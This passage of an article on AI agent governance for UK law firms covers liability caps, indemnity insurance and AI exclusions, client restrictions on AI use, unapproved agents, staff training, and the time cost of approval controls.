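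*The AI governance gap in law firms and why it matters now* (Legal Futures, 2026) reports AspiraCloud's finding that 33% of UK law firms were using AI without a formal policy and another 44% were exploring AI but hadn't adopted it. At most 23% were therefore using AI under a policy, so firms without a policy outnumbered those with one among firms that had adopted AI. AspiraCloud sells IT services to law firms, so it has a commercial interest in firms being concerned about this.

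In a survey by Icertis, which sells contract software, only 23% of legal teams had a comprehensive, documented policy for AI agents, and 34% had a general AI policy that they thought covered agents well enough. At least 43% therefore had neither. Nearly a quarter said their AI occasionally operated autonomously, and almost 10% said human review was already the exception.

Figures on how many firms use agents need the same care. Harvey's article says 68% of law firms and in-house teams are already deploying them. Legal IT Insider's *RSGI's second Harvey report shows jump in adoption* (2026) shows that the figure comes from research Harvey commissioned among 87 of its own customers, so it is weak evidence about other firms. But 21% of the law firms in that group had more than 50 agents in production, which is too many to keep track of from memory.

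### Who pays when an agent causes a loss

A client that loses money will normally claim against the firm, with which it has a contract. The firm will then turn to its supplier and its insurer, but it may not recover much from either. Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage* reports that most suppliers of AI software significantly limit their liability. A liability cap sets the most a supplier will pay. An indemnity is a promise to cover a specified kind of loss, so one that covers only copyright claims would not cover losses from a missed deadline.

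Accepting a low cap can also endanger the firm's own insurance. An insurer that pays a claim can usually try to recover the money from whoever else was at fault. Browne Jacobson warns that indemnity policies commonly exclude cases where the insured has limited those rights by contract. A firm could therefore lose cover without knowing it by accepting a supplier's standard terms.

The figures in the next table are invented. Suppose the tenant loses £800,000 because the contract review agent gave the wrong renewal date, and the supplier is half to blame. Under its insurance policy, the firm pays the first £50,000 of a claim itself (the excess). Where there is a cap, it is £60,000.

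| Contract and policy | Supplier pays | Insurer pays, after recovery | Firm pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, and the policy covers the claim | £400,000 | £350,000 | £50,000 |
| Cap, and the policy covers the claim | £60,000 | £690,000 | £50,000 |
| Cap, and an exclusion applies | £60,000 | Nothing | £740,000 |

A supplier's liability cap costs the firm nothing directly while the firm's insurance covers the claim, which may be why firms accept low caps. If the policy excludes the claim, the firm bears any loss above the cap. Before signing, the firm should send the supplier's terms to its broker and get the insurer's written agreement that the cap won't affect cover.

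Many indemnity policies still don't mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover, because an ordinary promise to pay for professional negligence may include mistakes made with AI. A broker quoted in IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms* said the vast majority of American law firm policies had no express AI exclusion. But Insurance Insider US's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks* reported in 2026 that law firms could be the first professionals to face tighter wording. Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology* says AIG and WR Berkley have sought US regulatory approval for broad AI exclusions, but adds that an insurer with approval may never use them.

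*AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to insurers at the Lloyd's Market Association, gives the text of one such "absolute exclusion". The exclusion removes cover for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence by any person". It expressly includes claims over inadequate AI policies or training, and over promises made by a chatbot, so it would apply if the intake agent offered the warehouse manager a fee the firm never charges. It applies however carefully the firm used the agent, so keeping an excellent register would not restore cover.

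The specimen definition of AI in the same presentation covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce content, recommendations or decisions. It closely follows the definition in the EU's AI Act but leaves out the Act's reference to "varying levels of autonomy". An insurance policy with this definition would treat an agent that emailed the landlord the same way as an assistant that drafted the email, so a firm couldn't protect its cover by keeping only the assistant.

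Solicitors in England and Wales have some protection against insurers excluding AI. They must buy indemnity insurance on minimum terms set by the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), and AI is not among the exclusions those terms allow. An insurer could still exclude AI from cover that a firm buys above the compulsory amount, which the largest claims would rely on.

Agents also make it more likely that one cause will lead to many claims. A policy's aggregation clause can treat related claims as one claim with one limit. If the contract review agent misread the same standard clause for 40 tenants and each lost £200,000, the total would be £8 million. A firm with a £3 million limit for each claim would be fully covered if the claims counted separately, but £5 million short if they counted as one. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, of the law firm Slaughter and May, discuss a report's forecast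 that insurers will strengthen these clauses because one flaw in a widely used AI platform could trigger simultaneous claims.

Cyber insurance mainly covers the cost of responding to a security incident, such as investigating it, restoring data and notifying people. A policy that requires unauthorised access may not cover the loss if an agent deletes files using its own valid login. Fenwick, an American law firm, warns of "gap risk", where several policies each narrow their AI cover and none covers the claim. Gallagher (2026), another broker, advises firms to work out which policy would cover each kind of claim. The firm can use the register to take its three agents to the broker and ask about a wrong deadline, a leaked file and an unauthorised engagement letter.

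It also helps the firm answer its insurer's questions. Hopkins suggests that insurers ask who checks the output and what qualifications they have, what training users get, whether clients have consented to the use of their data, and how contracts divide the risk. The report that Francis-Pike and colleagues discuss suggests that premiums may come to reflect the quality of a firm's governance.

A firm that insures its agents still needs lawyers to supervise them. Goodman reports that Crosby, a law firm built around AI, wants liability insurance for its agents so that they can work without a lawyer reviewing every output. A policy might pay a client after a mistake, but Goodman points out that unsupervised output wouldn't meet the professional requirements for legal advice.

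### When a client restricts AI

The managing partner of Norton Rose Fulbright said in Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* that most of the firm's clients expect lawyers to use AI, but that those in highly regulated sectors have "different tolerances". Fewer than 20% of clients formally require their law firms to use AI, according to Passle's *Thomson Reuters 2026*.

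Many clients may not know that their lawyers use AI, so they may not think to restrict it. In a 2026 survey by the software company Clio, only 7% of clients in the UK and Ireland recalled their lawyer disclosing the use of AI on their matter, the Law Society Gazette reports. Some may have forgotten, and some matters may not have involved AI. Even a client who agreed to "AI-assisted drafting" may not expect an agent to search its files, so the firm should ask about agents separately in its engagement letter. The letter could offer a choice of no AI, assistants only, or agents within stated limits.

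A restriction recorded only in that letter won't stop an agent. The firm should also record it on the matter in the document system, where software can refuse the agent access. The restriction must cover copies of the client's documents too. Suppose the warehouse tenant allows agents, but the precedent bank contains an old lease from another client who forbids all AI. The research agent would then use that lease while working for the tenant. The firm should therefore label every copy as restricted and remove restricted documents from any collection that agents search.

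Legal departments can restrict what outside firms do with their information, but the business may give the department's own lawyers an agent that was not designed for legal work. The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026) asks in-house solicitors to take particular care with such tools and to consider whether the employer's interest in using more AI conflicts with their professional duties. A department should therefore keep its own register and hold its own agents to the limits it sets for outside firms.

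### Unapproved agents and training

Staff may connect an agent before the firm has approved one. LexisNexis' *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), based on 1,400 professionals in many fields, found that employees don't wait for approved tools. AspiraCloud describes lawyers using AI on personal accounts and pasting client documents into public tools, and firms switching on Microsoft Copilot without reviewing what it can reach. A personal agent linked to a work mailbox can do more harm than these practices, because it may be able to read years of email and send new messages.

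The firm can require an administrator's permission before any outside program connects to its mail or document system, and review the list of connections each month. That won't catch the "computer use" agents IMDA describes, which operate a screen and browser as a person would and need no such connection. To control those, the firm also has to limit which programs and browser extensions staff can install on work machines.

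Training should cover what each agent can do as well as how to prompt it. Lawyers need to know which actions take effect immediately, what a faulty run looks like and how to cut off an agent's access. Only 23% of professionals in a LexisNexis survey had received any mandatory AI training. A useful exercise would be to give each new user a dummy lease matter with an early draft in the folder and check whether they notice that the agent used it.

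Lockton and IMDA also worry that lawyers will lose skills when agents take over routine work. IMDA treats this as a threat to business continuity, because staff may be unable to do the job when an agent fails. Losing these skills also affects supervision, because a junior lawyer who has never reviewed a lease by hand will struggle to see what an agent missed. The firm could have trainees review some contracts themselves before comparing their notes with the agent's.

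### When controls cost more than they save

These controls may defeat their own purpose. If the approved agent stops for permission at every step, a busy lawyer will either lose the time it was meant to save or use an unmonitored tool on her phone. IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes "impractical at scale".

The time a firm saves by using agents depends heavily on where it places its controls. In a hypothetical firm, agents do 300 tasks a month with 25 steps each, and each task saves a lawyer half an hour, for a total of 150 hours. Approving every step at one minute each would take 125 hours, leaving a net saving of 25 hours. One careful ten-minute review per task would take 50 hours, leaving 100.

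A firm can therefore answer the objection by relying mainly on controls that lawyers don't notice. Confining the contract review agent to one matter or leaving out a payment tool takes no one's time while the agent works. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, made a similar change to its controls after an early rollout of coding agents, according to IMDA. It let users run agents in a sandbox, a closed environment where some commands no longer needed approval, and simplified the complicated set-up for connecting outside tools.

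The GovTech case study gives no figures on whether easier controls keep staff away from unapproved tools, so it doesn't prove that they do. The users it describes were also software developers, who can test code in a closed environment before anyone relies on it, while nobody can test a letter to the landlord that way. Some legal work will stay slow because a lawyer has to read it before it leaves the firm. The firm shouldn't use an agent for a task if the agent saves less time than the reading takes.

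The firm can check whether it has the balance right by recording how long approvals take, what they catch and how many unapproved connections it finds. If lawyers keep connecting their own agents to do research, the approved research agent is probably too slow or too limited, and the firm should improve it as well as block the connections. If an approval step for filing documents has caught nothing in six months, not even mistakes the firm planted, it is wasting time, and the firm could replace it with a log and a weekly check of a sample of filings.
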